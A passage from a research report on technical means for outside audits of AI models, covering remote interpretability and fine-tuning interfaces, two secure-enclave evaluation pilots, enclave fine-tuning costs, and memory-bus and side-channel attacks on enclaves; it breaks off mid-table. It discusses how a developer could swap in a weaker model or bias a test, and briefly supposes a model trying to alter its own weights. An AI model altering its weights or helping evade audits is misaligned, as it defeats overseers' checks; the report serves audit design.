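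Reinforcement learning ended sooner. OpenAI had offered it for the reasoning model o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned versions. OpenAI didn't open its GPT-5 models to self-serve fine-tuning. An auditor starting in late 2026 therefore had no self-serve way to fine-tune any OpenAI model, and a long-standing customer could train only models that OpenAI was about to retire.

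These dates apply only to OpenAI's self-serve platform. OpenAI could still make a private arrangement with an auditor, and cloud companies have sold fine-tuning of closed models on separate terms, as Amazon did with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

### Which methods each interface permits

The interfaces overlap less than their shared purpose might suggest:

| Method | NNsight on NDIF | Tinker | OpenAI's self-serve platform |
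|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Yes, for every possible token | Yes, for tokens the user specifies | For a few of the likeliest tokens, on some models |
| Probes on activations | Yes | No | No |
| Steering | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient search over inputs | Yes | No | No |
| LoRA | Yes, if the user writes the training loop | Yes | Fine-tuning for existing customers until January 2027; OpenAI chooses how to change the weights |
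| Full fine-tuning | No lasting changes to the shared weights | No | The customer can't select it |
| Reinforcement learning | Possible in principle, if the user writes it | Yes, with any reward | On o4-mini, until October 2026 |
| Models | Open | Open | Closed |

An auditor who wants to use every method except full fine-tuning would need something like NNsight to access the model's internals and something like Tinker to train it. One host could offer both. Without gradients, a Tinker user can still search for prompts by trial and error, using log-probabilities to judge which changes help, but this takes many more queries than a search with gradients.

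Full fine-tuning is missing from these interfaces more for economic reasons than technical ones, because it requires a separate copy of all the weights for each user. A developer could still run the fine-tuning for an auditor on its own machines and return only the test results.

### What the auditor has to take on trust

An auditor working remotely has to trust that the host is running the model it claims to run. NNsight's skeleton doesn't prove this, because the user's computer downloads it from the model's page on Hugging Face, a public repository, rather than from the machine that runs the experiment. The auditor can check the host's claim about an open model by running a few prompts on a separate copy and comparing the activations, but has no separate copy of a closed model.

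A dishonest developer could give the auditor a weaker model, or one trained further to hide a capability. Goyal and colleagues found that access to scores and activations would make substituted responses easier to spot. An auditor could also repeat some prompts throughout the audit to check that the host hasn't switched models. The numbers may not match exactly even if the host is honest. Thinking Machines warns that a model's probabilities during training commonly differ from those recorded during sampling, because the computations are not fully deterministic.

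The host could also cheat during training by skipping some of the steps and reporting a falling error anyway. One check is to include an invented fact in the training examples and ask the model about it afterwards. A correct answer would be good evidence that some training took place, but it wouldn't prove that the host used the rank, learning rate or number of steps the auditor asked for.

The auditor also has to trust the host not to read or keep the tests. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the host must decrypt the prompts to run them and can easily turn tokens back into text. Tinker's division of labour hides the grading program and the formula for a custom loss from the host, but the host still sees every problem, every attempt and the advantage the auditor assigned to each attempt. Together, these reveal which answers the auditor considered correct. In supervised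 training, the auditor sends the host the answers directly.

Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the software it is running, could reduce the need for trust on both points. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used it in a pilot with GPT-2, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, and suggest adding NNsight so that outsiders could propose experiments without learning the details of a model's design. NNsight would currently reveal some of those details, because the skeleton gives the name and shape of every layer. To hide them, a developer would have to supply a reduced skeleton that exposes only certain layers, and the auditor could probe and steer only those. This might be enough for reference-grafting, but only if the exposed layers included those the method's search would have picked.

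## Two enclave pilots: GPT-2 in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2026

Two pilots have tested whether separate organisations can run an audit together inside a secure enclave. The 2024 pilot used a public model and public questions, while the 2026 pilot used a commercial Google model and questions that Google had never seen.

### How an enclave works, from the chip upward

The processor isolates an enclave from all other software on the machine. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, this includes the operating system and the hypervisor, the program a cloud company uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one server. Intel's version of the technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

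The protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip, and it fails if they leak. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery.

The chip generates a separate key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory modules and read them would find only encrypted data.

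Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave is itself dishonest, so users need to know what is running. The machine keeps a record by hashing each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a number that a fixed formula computes from a file, and changing the file in any way almost certainly changes the number. Each layer hashes the next one before starting it and combines the result with the record so far:

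new record = hash(old record, next layer)

Suppose the formula multiplies the old record by 7, adds the next layer's number and keeps the last two digits. If the firmware's number is 12, the operating system's 45 and the application's 83, the record goes from 0 to 12, then 29, then 86. If someone alters the operating system and its number becomes 46, the record goes from 12 to 30 and ends at 93. The altered operating system can't correct this afterwards, because software can add to the record but can't rewrite it. A forger could easily find other layers that end at 86 with this toy formula, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash, which is hundreds of bits long.

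The chip then uses its key to sign a report containing these measurements, a random number the user has just supplied, and a public key the enclave created when it started. The random number proves the report is new. The user sets up an encrypted connection with the public key, so the data can reach only the enclave that the report describes.

A record of 86 shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what the software does. Reproducible builds solve this problem. If the source code is public and everyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, an auditor can compile it, calculate the expected record and compare the two. Auditors can also rely on other people to do this, since one honest person who gets a different number is enough to expose a substitution. The auditor releases the test questions only if the signature, the random number and every measurement are correct. The developer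 makes the same checks before releasing the weights.

Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because the source code is secret. *Double Blind Evals* treats this as tolerable because users already have to trust the manufacturer's signature, and every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target just one of them.

An enclave's measurements can also be correct when its software is unsafe. For example, an enclave that allows remote logins would produce a valid report and still let an administrator in. Google's enclave system, Confidential Space, therefore disables remote login, runs a single program and then stops, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*.

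### Two owners and one machine

These guarantees protect one customer from a cloud company. In an audit, two users of the same machine also need protection from each other. In the classic version of this problem, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Both read the program, check that the enclave is running it, and upload their balances.

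This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But a developer may consider the code that runs its model a trade secret, and an auditor may want to hide how it grades the answers. The 2024 pilot avoided this problem by letting both sides read everything.

### 2024: a rehearsal with public assets

Trask and colleagues ran the first pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask's organisation, OpenMined, is a non-profit that develops PySyft, open-source software for running approved code on data that the code's author can't see. The pilot used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the Institute's confidential tests.

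Anthropic and the Institute each set up a server with its real asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and the conditions for running it. Both organisations reviewed and signed all the code. Their servers then sent the model and the questions to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which combined AMD's technology with an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing. The enclave ran the test, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

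The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the assets, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

The 71 seconds don't indicate how long a real audit would take, because five questions for GPT-2 require hardly any computing. The 27 minutes are more informative but probably an underestimate, because neither side had a secret to protect. Trask and colleagues also planned to measure how long each organisation took to approve the pilot internally, but they report no figure. Participants found the technical detail excessive and wanted something like a web browser's padlock, which indicates a secure connection without listing the certificates behind it.

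In the GPT-2 pilot, the researcher could see the model's entire architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but wouldn't be with a commercial model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the main goal of having two organisations trust an enclave with actually confidential assets.

Between the two pilots, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed a different use of enclaves, which was to let users check whether the model they are dealing with has passed an audit. Its prototype loads a model, a dataset and audit code into an enclave on Amazon's cloud and publishes the signed results in a public registry. Running the benchmarks this way cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary inference on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. The gap with the GPU is why an enclave that includes one matters for larger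 models.

### 2026: a commercial model and secret prompts

Google DeepMind announced the second pilot and released its technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, on 27 August 2026. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google had called this model the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 models when it became generally available in July 2025. For the pilot, the model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX.

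Two auditors tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite separately. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private set, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

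Both sets appear to have tested mainly whether the model would produce harmful content. A model that refuses does well on such a test whatever it knows, so even a published score would have revealed little about hidden capabilities. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies themselves, then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale numerical results, but no score was published. AVERI took no payment for the work, though MINT Research reports that it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

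*Double Blind Evals* sets out the general procedure:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both parties request the signed report and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the tests.
4. Each party uploads its private asset and its code, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
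5. Each party reviews the other's code, along with proof that the hidden parts use only permitted functions.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party or parties they chose in advance.

As in 2024, most of the effort was human work. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and cites an NVIDIA figure of under 5% for the computing overhead.

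### Approving code that nobody can read

The hidden parts in step 5 are the main technical advance on the first pilot. They work because even a secret program consists of ordinary operations. The miniature enzyme model, for example, multiplies activations by weights, adds the products, takes exponentials and divides. All four operations are in public software libraries, and none can open a network connection. The developer could black out the lines that show how the model combines them. The tool syft-restrict then checks that those lines use only functions on an agreed allow-list. The auditor doesn't learn what the hidden lines calculate, but knows that they can't send the prompts anywhere.

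That is enough to protect the prompts, but it doesn't prove that the developer is testing the right model. For example, the permitted arithmetic could add 3 to the score for "Sorry" whenever a prompt mentions an enzyme. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because the report would contain a correct hash of the biased program. To check whether the enclave's model matches the one on sale, the auditor needs a separate test, such as sending both the same harmless prompts and comparing the replies.

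Auditors can hide parts of their own code in the same way, but that code needs a stricter allow-list. For example, an auditor could obtain the weights by adding zero to a weight matrix and receiving the result, which takes only arithmetic and no network access. *Double Blind Evals* therefore allows an auditor's hidden code to use only functions that leak none of the developer's intellectual property. This restriction is manageable when the code handles only prompts and replies.

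### Google's place in the chain of trust

The allow-list did not cover all of Google's code. Gemini relied on proprietary functions with no equivalent in open-source libraries, and the partners decided that replacing them was too much engineering work for a pilot. Google told AVERI that some code would be neither inspected nor covered by the allow-list, and AVERI accepted this. Inference code has to process prompts in readable form, so AVERI had to trust that the unchecked code didn't pass them on.

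AVERI also couldn't fully check the operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements for Confidential Space, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get an identical file. An auditor can confirm that the enclave runs the version Google published, but can't independently confirm that this version was built from the public source.

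Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. A different verifier was technically possible. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) tested the system with Intel's verification service for *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, a study that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. They found no major vulnerabilities and concluded that using Intel's service removes the need for implicit trust in Google. Their own threat analysis supports a weaker conclusion, because Intel's service compares the measurements with reference values that Google signs. Someone who tampered with the store of reference values could make Intel's service accept altered firmware.

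The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break them. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company, the model's owner, the supplier of the operating system and the verifier, and it was also the party from which AVERI wanted to keep the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google can't see the prompts, but the technical report has gaps that make this claim too confident. It seems that Google would have had to make a deliberate effort to see the prompts, which is still a real improvement on sending them through Google's ordinary interface.

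Human review also depends on how good the reviewers are. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, warns that PySyft up to version 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations and ran approved code without isolating it from the server. The Gemini pilot used a later version, 0.10, with the allow-list, but reviewers still had to judge whatever the allow-list didn't cover.

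### What approval would have to cover for white-box audits

Both pilots ran only inference, and neither let the auditor fine-tune the model or read its activations. The enclave protected AVERI's prompts better than ordinary black-box access would, but AVERI's access to Gemini was still black-box.

Hardware is one obstacle to going beyond the pilots. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes fine-tuning a large model entirely inside an enclave as impractical because of memory limits and slow performance. Even with ample hardware, the two sides would have to agree on much more than they did in the pilots.

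If the auditor could read activations, reviewers would have to control the results as well as the operations. Activations and scores together revealed the miniature's last layer, and an allow-list wouldn't have prevented this because each operation involved is harmless by itself. Limiting how much information leaves the enclave would help. In a model with 8,192 activations per layer, stored at 16 bits each, one layer's activations for one token take up about 131,000 bits, while the accuracy of a probe on 1,000 questions takes up about 10. The limit would have to apply to the whole audit, since many small results add up. Such rules could go in the custom input and output policies that PySyft already lets programmers attach to each piece of code, as OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes.

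The auditor's inputs also need checking. Google Cloud warns that one party could craft its data to reveal something about another party's data, and recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results. In an audit, too much noise could hide the effect that the auditor is trying to measure. A reviewer would also struggle to distinguish a gradient search from an attempt to extract the weights, because a gradient search deliberately crafts unusual inputs.

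Fine-tuning adds the problem of what to do with the trained model. The auditor's examples and the developer's weights, both secret, together determine the gradients that shape the adapter. A developer who kept the adapter might work out what the auditor was testing, and an auditor who took it away might learn something about the weights. If the training had removed the model's refusals, the modified model would also be dangerous. The simplest rule would be to destroy the adapter along with the enclave and agree beforehand who may query the modified model until then.

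The approved code would also need permission to change the model. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that an enclave could halt automatically if a model tried to alter its own weights, because the hash would no longer match. This safeguard would have to measure the weights repeatedly, not just when they load, and make an exception for the auditor's training.

Attestation could also expose a host that planned to skip training steps. LoRA's training procedure is public, so the developer could leave that part of the code readable while hiding the model's architecture. The auditor could then confirm the rank, learning rate and number of steps before sending any examples.

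Approving each run separately would be too slow. Hossain and colleagues' procedure tries 40 combinations of settings for one attack on one model. If each took the 27 minutes of preparation and approval that the 2024 pilot needed, the attack would require 18 hours of meetings. The parties would instead have to approve a range of settings and a maximum number of runs in advance, and let the auditor choose within those limits. The developer would also have to agree to train its model on examples it can't read. It couldn't screen them for dangerous material the way OpenAI's fine-tuning service does, so it would have to rely on limiting what leaves the enclave.

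## What fine-tuning inside an enclave requires and costs

The Gemini pilot ran on a single NVIDIA H100, a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Fine-tuning a large model takes far more memory, because the training algorithm stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes.

### Memory for 70 billion and a trillion parameters

Adam, the most common training algorithm, sets the size of each update from two running averages, one of a weight's gradient and one of the gradient's square. A typical set-up keeps the weight and its gradient in 16 bits, and keeps both averages and a more precise copy of the weight in 32 bits:

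2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (precise copy) + 4 (average gradient) + 4 (average square) = 16 bytes per parameter

Full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 TB, which would fill fourteen H100s before counting activations. With LoRA, the frozen weights take only 2 bytes each, or 140 GB in total. A rank-16 adapter covering every layer of Llama 3.3 70B has about 207 million parameters and needs another 3.3 GB. Two H100s can hold all of this, with about 17 GB left for activations.

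| Model and method | Memory before activations | H100s (80 GB) | B300s (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, LoRA | 143 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 70 billion, full fine-tuning | 1.12 TB | 14 | 4 |
| 1 trillion, LoRA | Just over 2 TB | 26 | 8 |
| 1 trillion, full fine-tuning | 16 TB | 200 | 56 |

The pilot's single H100 could hold a full fine-tuning run for a model of at most 5 billion parameters.

The number of GPUs matters because confidential mode, NVIDIA's extension of the enclave from the processor to the GPU, has so far worked only within one server. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a limit of eight GPUs for the Blackwell-generation B200 and B300. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a B300 server offers confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Servers from the earlier Hopper generation, such as those with H100s, give all their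 GPUs to one customer. LoRA on the 70-billion-parameter model would therefore tie up eight H100s even though it needs only two, but it would fit on one B300.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, report full fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s in confidential mode. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes fine-tuning entirely inside an enclave as impractical, but that view is out of date for models of this size.

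A model with a trillion parameters is harder to fine-tune in an enclave. LoRA would fit on one B300 server, and storing the frozen weights in 4 bits would cut them to 500 GB. Full fine-tuning would need 16 TB of memory, which would take seven B300 servers. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links among 72 GPUs in one rack, according to VentureBeat. Split across those GPUs, the 16 TB comes to 222 GB each, which is less than a B300 holds. Verma and Drean also mention confidential post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking, an open model of about a trillion parameters, on Hopper GPUs.

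For models that still don't fit, *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes training on ordinary machines and checking samples afterwards. The developer divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and sends the auditor hashes of the values entering and leaving each block. The auditor picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them. If the developer falsified 5% of the blocks, checking 60 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one. However, the developer sees the training examples because the run takes place outside the enclave.

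### Where encryption slows the work

Confidential mode hardly slows arithmetic on the GPU. Yin and Wang measured 1,574 trillion operations per second on a B300 without it and 1,570 with it. The GPU protects its own memory by controlling access instead of encrypting every byte, so the delays come mostly from data and commands that leave the chip.

**Between processor and GPU.** The GPU can't read the enclave's memory directly, so data pass through a shared staging area in encrypted form. This reduced the transfer rate on Yin and Wang's B300 from 55 to 11 GB per second. Commands slow down too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each command to start a calculation took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. The resulting delay is roughly

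extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

In one test, a model issued about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and starting it with a single command. In a synthetic test, recording the whole sequence reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs, which reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Hopper doesn't encrypt this traffic, yet Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per exchange on both generations, about 10 to 15 microseconds, so most of the delay must come from something other than encryption. Yin and Wang point out that attestation on a B300 server doesn't cover the host's software for grouping the GPUs and routing their traffic. This gap matters in an audit because the host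 may be the developer.

**Between machines.** GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through each server's processor and staging area. Suppose two servers each hold a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and share the training. Full fine-tuning would produce 140 GB of gradients to exchange at every step, which would take 14 seconds through one GPU's channel at 10 GB per second. LoRA would produce 0.4 GB, which would take 0.04 seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, so the cost of full fine-tuning across seven servers is uncertain.

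### Measured overheads

Neither enclave pilot measured its computing overhead. Both cite an NVIDIA figure of under 5%, which dates from 2023 and was not measured during fine-tuning.

Independent measurements of how much confidential computing slows inference on the H100 vary. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found speed losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot used. They report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, as percentages of the slower, confidential speed. As percentages of the ordinary speed, which the table uses throughout, the losses are 15% and 17%.

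| Work | Hardware | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| Inference, 7 and 30 billion parameters | One H100 | 15% and 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Inference, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, tuned software | One to eight B200s | Under 1% to about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, 397 billion parameters | B300 | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
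| LoRA, Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | 32% | Verma and Drean |
| Full fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | 18% | Verma and Drean |
| LoRA, Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | 30% | Verma and Drean |
| Full fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Training, 41 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |

Much of the variation in inference slowdown comes from software. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on one model by changing a single scheduling option. An auditor who rents a confidential GPU and installs standard software may therefore lose a third of the GPU's speed, while a specialist loses almost none.

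The four fine-tuning figures need some caution because Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing, and ran each configuration only once per mode. The losses are well above 5%, though, so Tinfoil's commercial interest is unlikely to have inflated them. LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning because it does less arithmetic per step while the fixed delays stay much the same. Running LoRA on one GPU might reduce the loss because it removes the traffic between GPUs and avoids Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, in which Verma and Drean found that commands were slower.

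Older estimates of the slowdown were much higher. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took almost 9 times as long on average with an enclave's encryption, and 42 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending gradients in larger batches reduced that to 3 times. The later measurements on real hardware are a better guide, because NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for this kind of training and Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption with their own code.

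### Which methods could run

The table gives the requirements for a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s, leaving aside how confidential servers group their GPUs.

| Method | GPUs | Network access | Results the auditor needs | Evidence from confidential runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 2 | None | Accuracy | Interpretability tools on Hopper |
| Steering | 2 | None | Scores and replies | Interpretability tools on Hopper |
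| Gradient search over inputs | 2 or more | None | The prompt it found and the reply | Indirect: training also computes gradients |
| LoRA | 2 or more | None | Error curves, scores, some transcripts | Yes, on models of 31 and 70 billion parameters |
| Full fine-tuning | 14 or more | None beyond the training machines | Same as LoRA | Yes, on the same two models |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | 4 or more with LoRA | Depends on the tools | Same, plus records of tool use | Indirect: inference and training have each run |

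**Probes and steering** need little more memory than ordinary inference. Verma and Drean, working with the think tank Pour Demain, measured the overhead of vLLM-Lens, a tool for studying a model's internals. Such tools may have to stop the model at each layer, which rules out recorded command sequences. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, doing without recorded sequences cut generation speed from 1,772 to 246 tokens per second, and turning on confidential mode cut it further to 127. A probe that only reads prompts avoids most of this slowdown because it needs just one pass per question. If a pass takes 2,000 commands, confidential mode adds about 24 milliseconds, or 24 seconds for 1,000 questions.

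**Gradient search over inputs** keeps the weights frozen but has to store activations for the backward pass. The longest search by Che and colleagues took 25,600 forward passes. If confidential mode added 24 milliseconds to each, those passes would take about ten minutes longer in total, and the backward passes would add some more time. The search needs no outside connection, and a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 contains only about 340 bits.

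**LoRA and full fine-tuning** have the most direct evidence. The measured runs used open models and didn't have to protect two organisations from each other, so they show only that the hardware can do the work and how fast. For an audit of a closed model, the developer would also have to adapt its own training code to confidential GPUs. Some developers use other kinds of chip, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes enclave support for those as inconsistent.

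**Reinforcement learning with tools** is the hardest to contain. It usually keeps one copy of the model for training and another for generating attempts, and an automated grader may need its own memory. A command line and a practice network for the model to attack can run inside the enclave. A web browser is a bigger problem because every search query sends text out of the enclave, which could reveal the auditor's questions or something about the model. The auditor could use a saved collection of web pages instead, but this would underestimate the abilities of a model that is good at finding material outside that collection.

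### What may leave the enclave

Raw gradients must stay inside the enclave because an auditor could use them to work out the activations, and then the weights. If an auditor trained the miniature enzyme model on the GAATTC question, the gradients for the two "Sorry" weights would be 0.72 and 1.44. Each gradient is the probability of "Sorry", 0.72, times an activation, so the auditor could divide by 0.72 to get the activations, 1 and 2. With the activations and scores from two such questions, the auditor could solve for the weights.

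Gradients also reveal the auditor's material. In full fine-tuning, the gradient for the input layer is normally zero for every token that doesn't appear in the examples. A developer who saw this gradient could list the words in the auditor's secret questions.

An adapter combines many gradients, so it is harder to decode, but it can hold a lot of information. At 16 bits per parameter, the rank-16 adapter takes up 414 MB. An auditor who controlled the training code could copy some of the model's weights into it, and about 340 such adapters could carry all 140 GB. Fixing the training code in advance would prevent this simple form of theft, but keeping the adapter inside the enclave is safer. The auditor loses little by leaving it there, since it is useful only with the model.

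Limits on other results can harm the audit more. If the auditor receives only a final score, they can't tell whether a run failed because the model lacks the capability, the learning rate was wrong or the grader had a bug. Wallace and colleagues could explain why gpt-oss did badly at hacking because they could see it misusing its tools. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode also disables the GPU's profiling tools and usual timers, which makes a slow run harder to diagnose.

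The results an auditor needs to take out of the enclave are small compared with the weights. Two error curves of 100 points for each of 40 runs take up 16 KB, and 100 transcripts of 5,000 tokens take up about 1 MB. An output limit of a few megabytes would allow both and still be less than one ten-thousandth of the model's size. The limit would not prevent a leak of something short and valuable, such as a description of the architecture, so the developer would still need to check the code that produces the results. The auditor would also need to handle transcripts on dangerous subjects securely.

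### A priced example

Suppose an auditor tests a 70-billion-parameter model on B300s at an assumed round price of $6 per GPU per hour. The totals are proportional to this price. The auditor tries 40 LoRA settings on one GPU, and each run would take two hours to train and test without encryption. The developer repeats the best run with full fine-tuning on eight GPUs, which would take three hours.

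The auditor also does one reinforcement learning run with 320,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each. Eight GPUs generate 5,000 tokens per second, close to what Asad and Grunseid measured for a different model on eight busy B200s. The estimate excludes time spent updating the weights and waiting for tools.

| Part of the audit | GPU-hours without encryption | Assumed loss | GPU-hours in the enclave | Cost |
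|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 LoRA runs | 80 | 30% | 114 | $680 |
| One full fine-tuning run | 24 | 21% | 30 | $180 |
| Generating attempts, tuned software | 711 | 3% | 733 | $4,400 |
| Generating attempts, standard software | 711 | 35% | 1,094 | $6,600 |

The total is about $5,300 with tuned software, including roughly $400 for encryption, and about $7,400 with standard software, including roughly $2,500 for encryption. Idle time during code review could easily cost more. In the procedure that *Double Blind Evals* describes, one party rents the enclave before both sides review the code, and keeping eight GPUs idle for two weeks of review would cost $16,000. The parties should therefore settle as much as they can using mock versions on cheaper machines.

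Even full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model would be inexpensive by a leading developer's standards. Ten hours on 56 B300s would cost $3,360 at $6 per GPU-hour, or about $10,000 if traffic between the servers tripled the time. The engineers' time needed to get the developer's training code running across seven confidential servers would cost more.

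## Physical and side-channel attacks on enclaves

An enclave audit puts two organisations' secrets on one machine, and whoever hosts that machine can open the case, replace the firmware and attach measuring equipment. Researchers have broken enclaves in two main ways. They have used side channels, inferring secrets from effects of a computation such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory traffic. They have also stolen the key that signs attestation reports, which lets an unprotected computer pass as a genuine enclave.

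### What encrypted memory still reveals

Server processors encrypt an enclave's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose the miniature enzyme model writes each reply to one address, where the chip encrypts "Sorry" as 4182 and "EcoRI" as 9037. An observer who sees these numbers and can also send questions to the same running enclave will soon learn which number goes with which reply, and can then read the replies to the auditor's questions without decrypting anything. The attack works best on data with few possible values.

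Researchers have used this weakness against neural networks in enclaves. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that stole a network's inputs. In an audit, those inputs would be the test questions.

GPUs have side channels too. *PAGE404* (2026) describes attacks on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. A spy program in one partition of a shared GPU could identify which of ten programs another customer was running with 94% accuracy. Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could also communicate through their use of memory, at 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings.

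These attacks did not target confidential mode, so they don't prove that an enclave would leak in the same way. If one did, an allow-list that bans network connections wouldn't stop hidden code from signalling to a program outside the enclave. At 8,500 bits per second, sending a megabyte of test questions would take 16 minutes, and sending the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take four years. This kind of leak therefore threatens the auditor's secrets much more than the developer's.

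*Kraken* (2026) reports that a consumer GPU running a language model emits electromagnetic signals that carry information about the computation and can be detected at a distance. It also notes that a thief targeting a public model fine-tuned with LoRA needs to extract only the adapter. A developer hosting an audit would likewise need to extract only the auditor's adapter, because it already has the original weights.

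### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The first two worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which uses an interposer to passively record memory traffic on servers with Intel SGX, an older enclave technology than the TDX used in the Gemini pilot. According to The Hacker News (2025), they extracted a secret attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. SC Media reports that this took less than 45 minutes.

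Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham. The device redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls, and KU Leuven puts its cost at under €50. SecurityWeek notes that the same group had earlier broken AMD's enclaves with BadRAM, using $10 of equipment. AMD responded by checking for duplicate memory addresses at startup, but Battering RAM evades that check by behaving normally until the server has started.

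*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The team built the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, according to the paper. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. An organisation that hosts its own server already has that control.

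The table also includes BadFuse, an attack that Shen and Qin published in 2026.

| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | GPU attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Physical | SGX attestation key | Not attacked |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Under €50 | Physical | Ability to read and write SGX memory, and to corrupt or replay encrypted memory | Not attacked |
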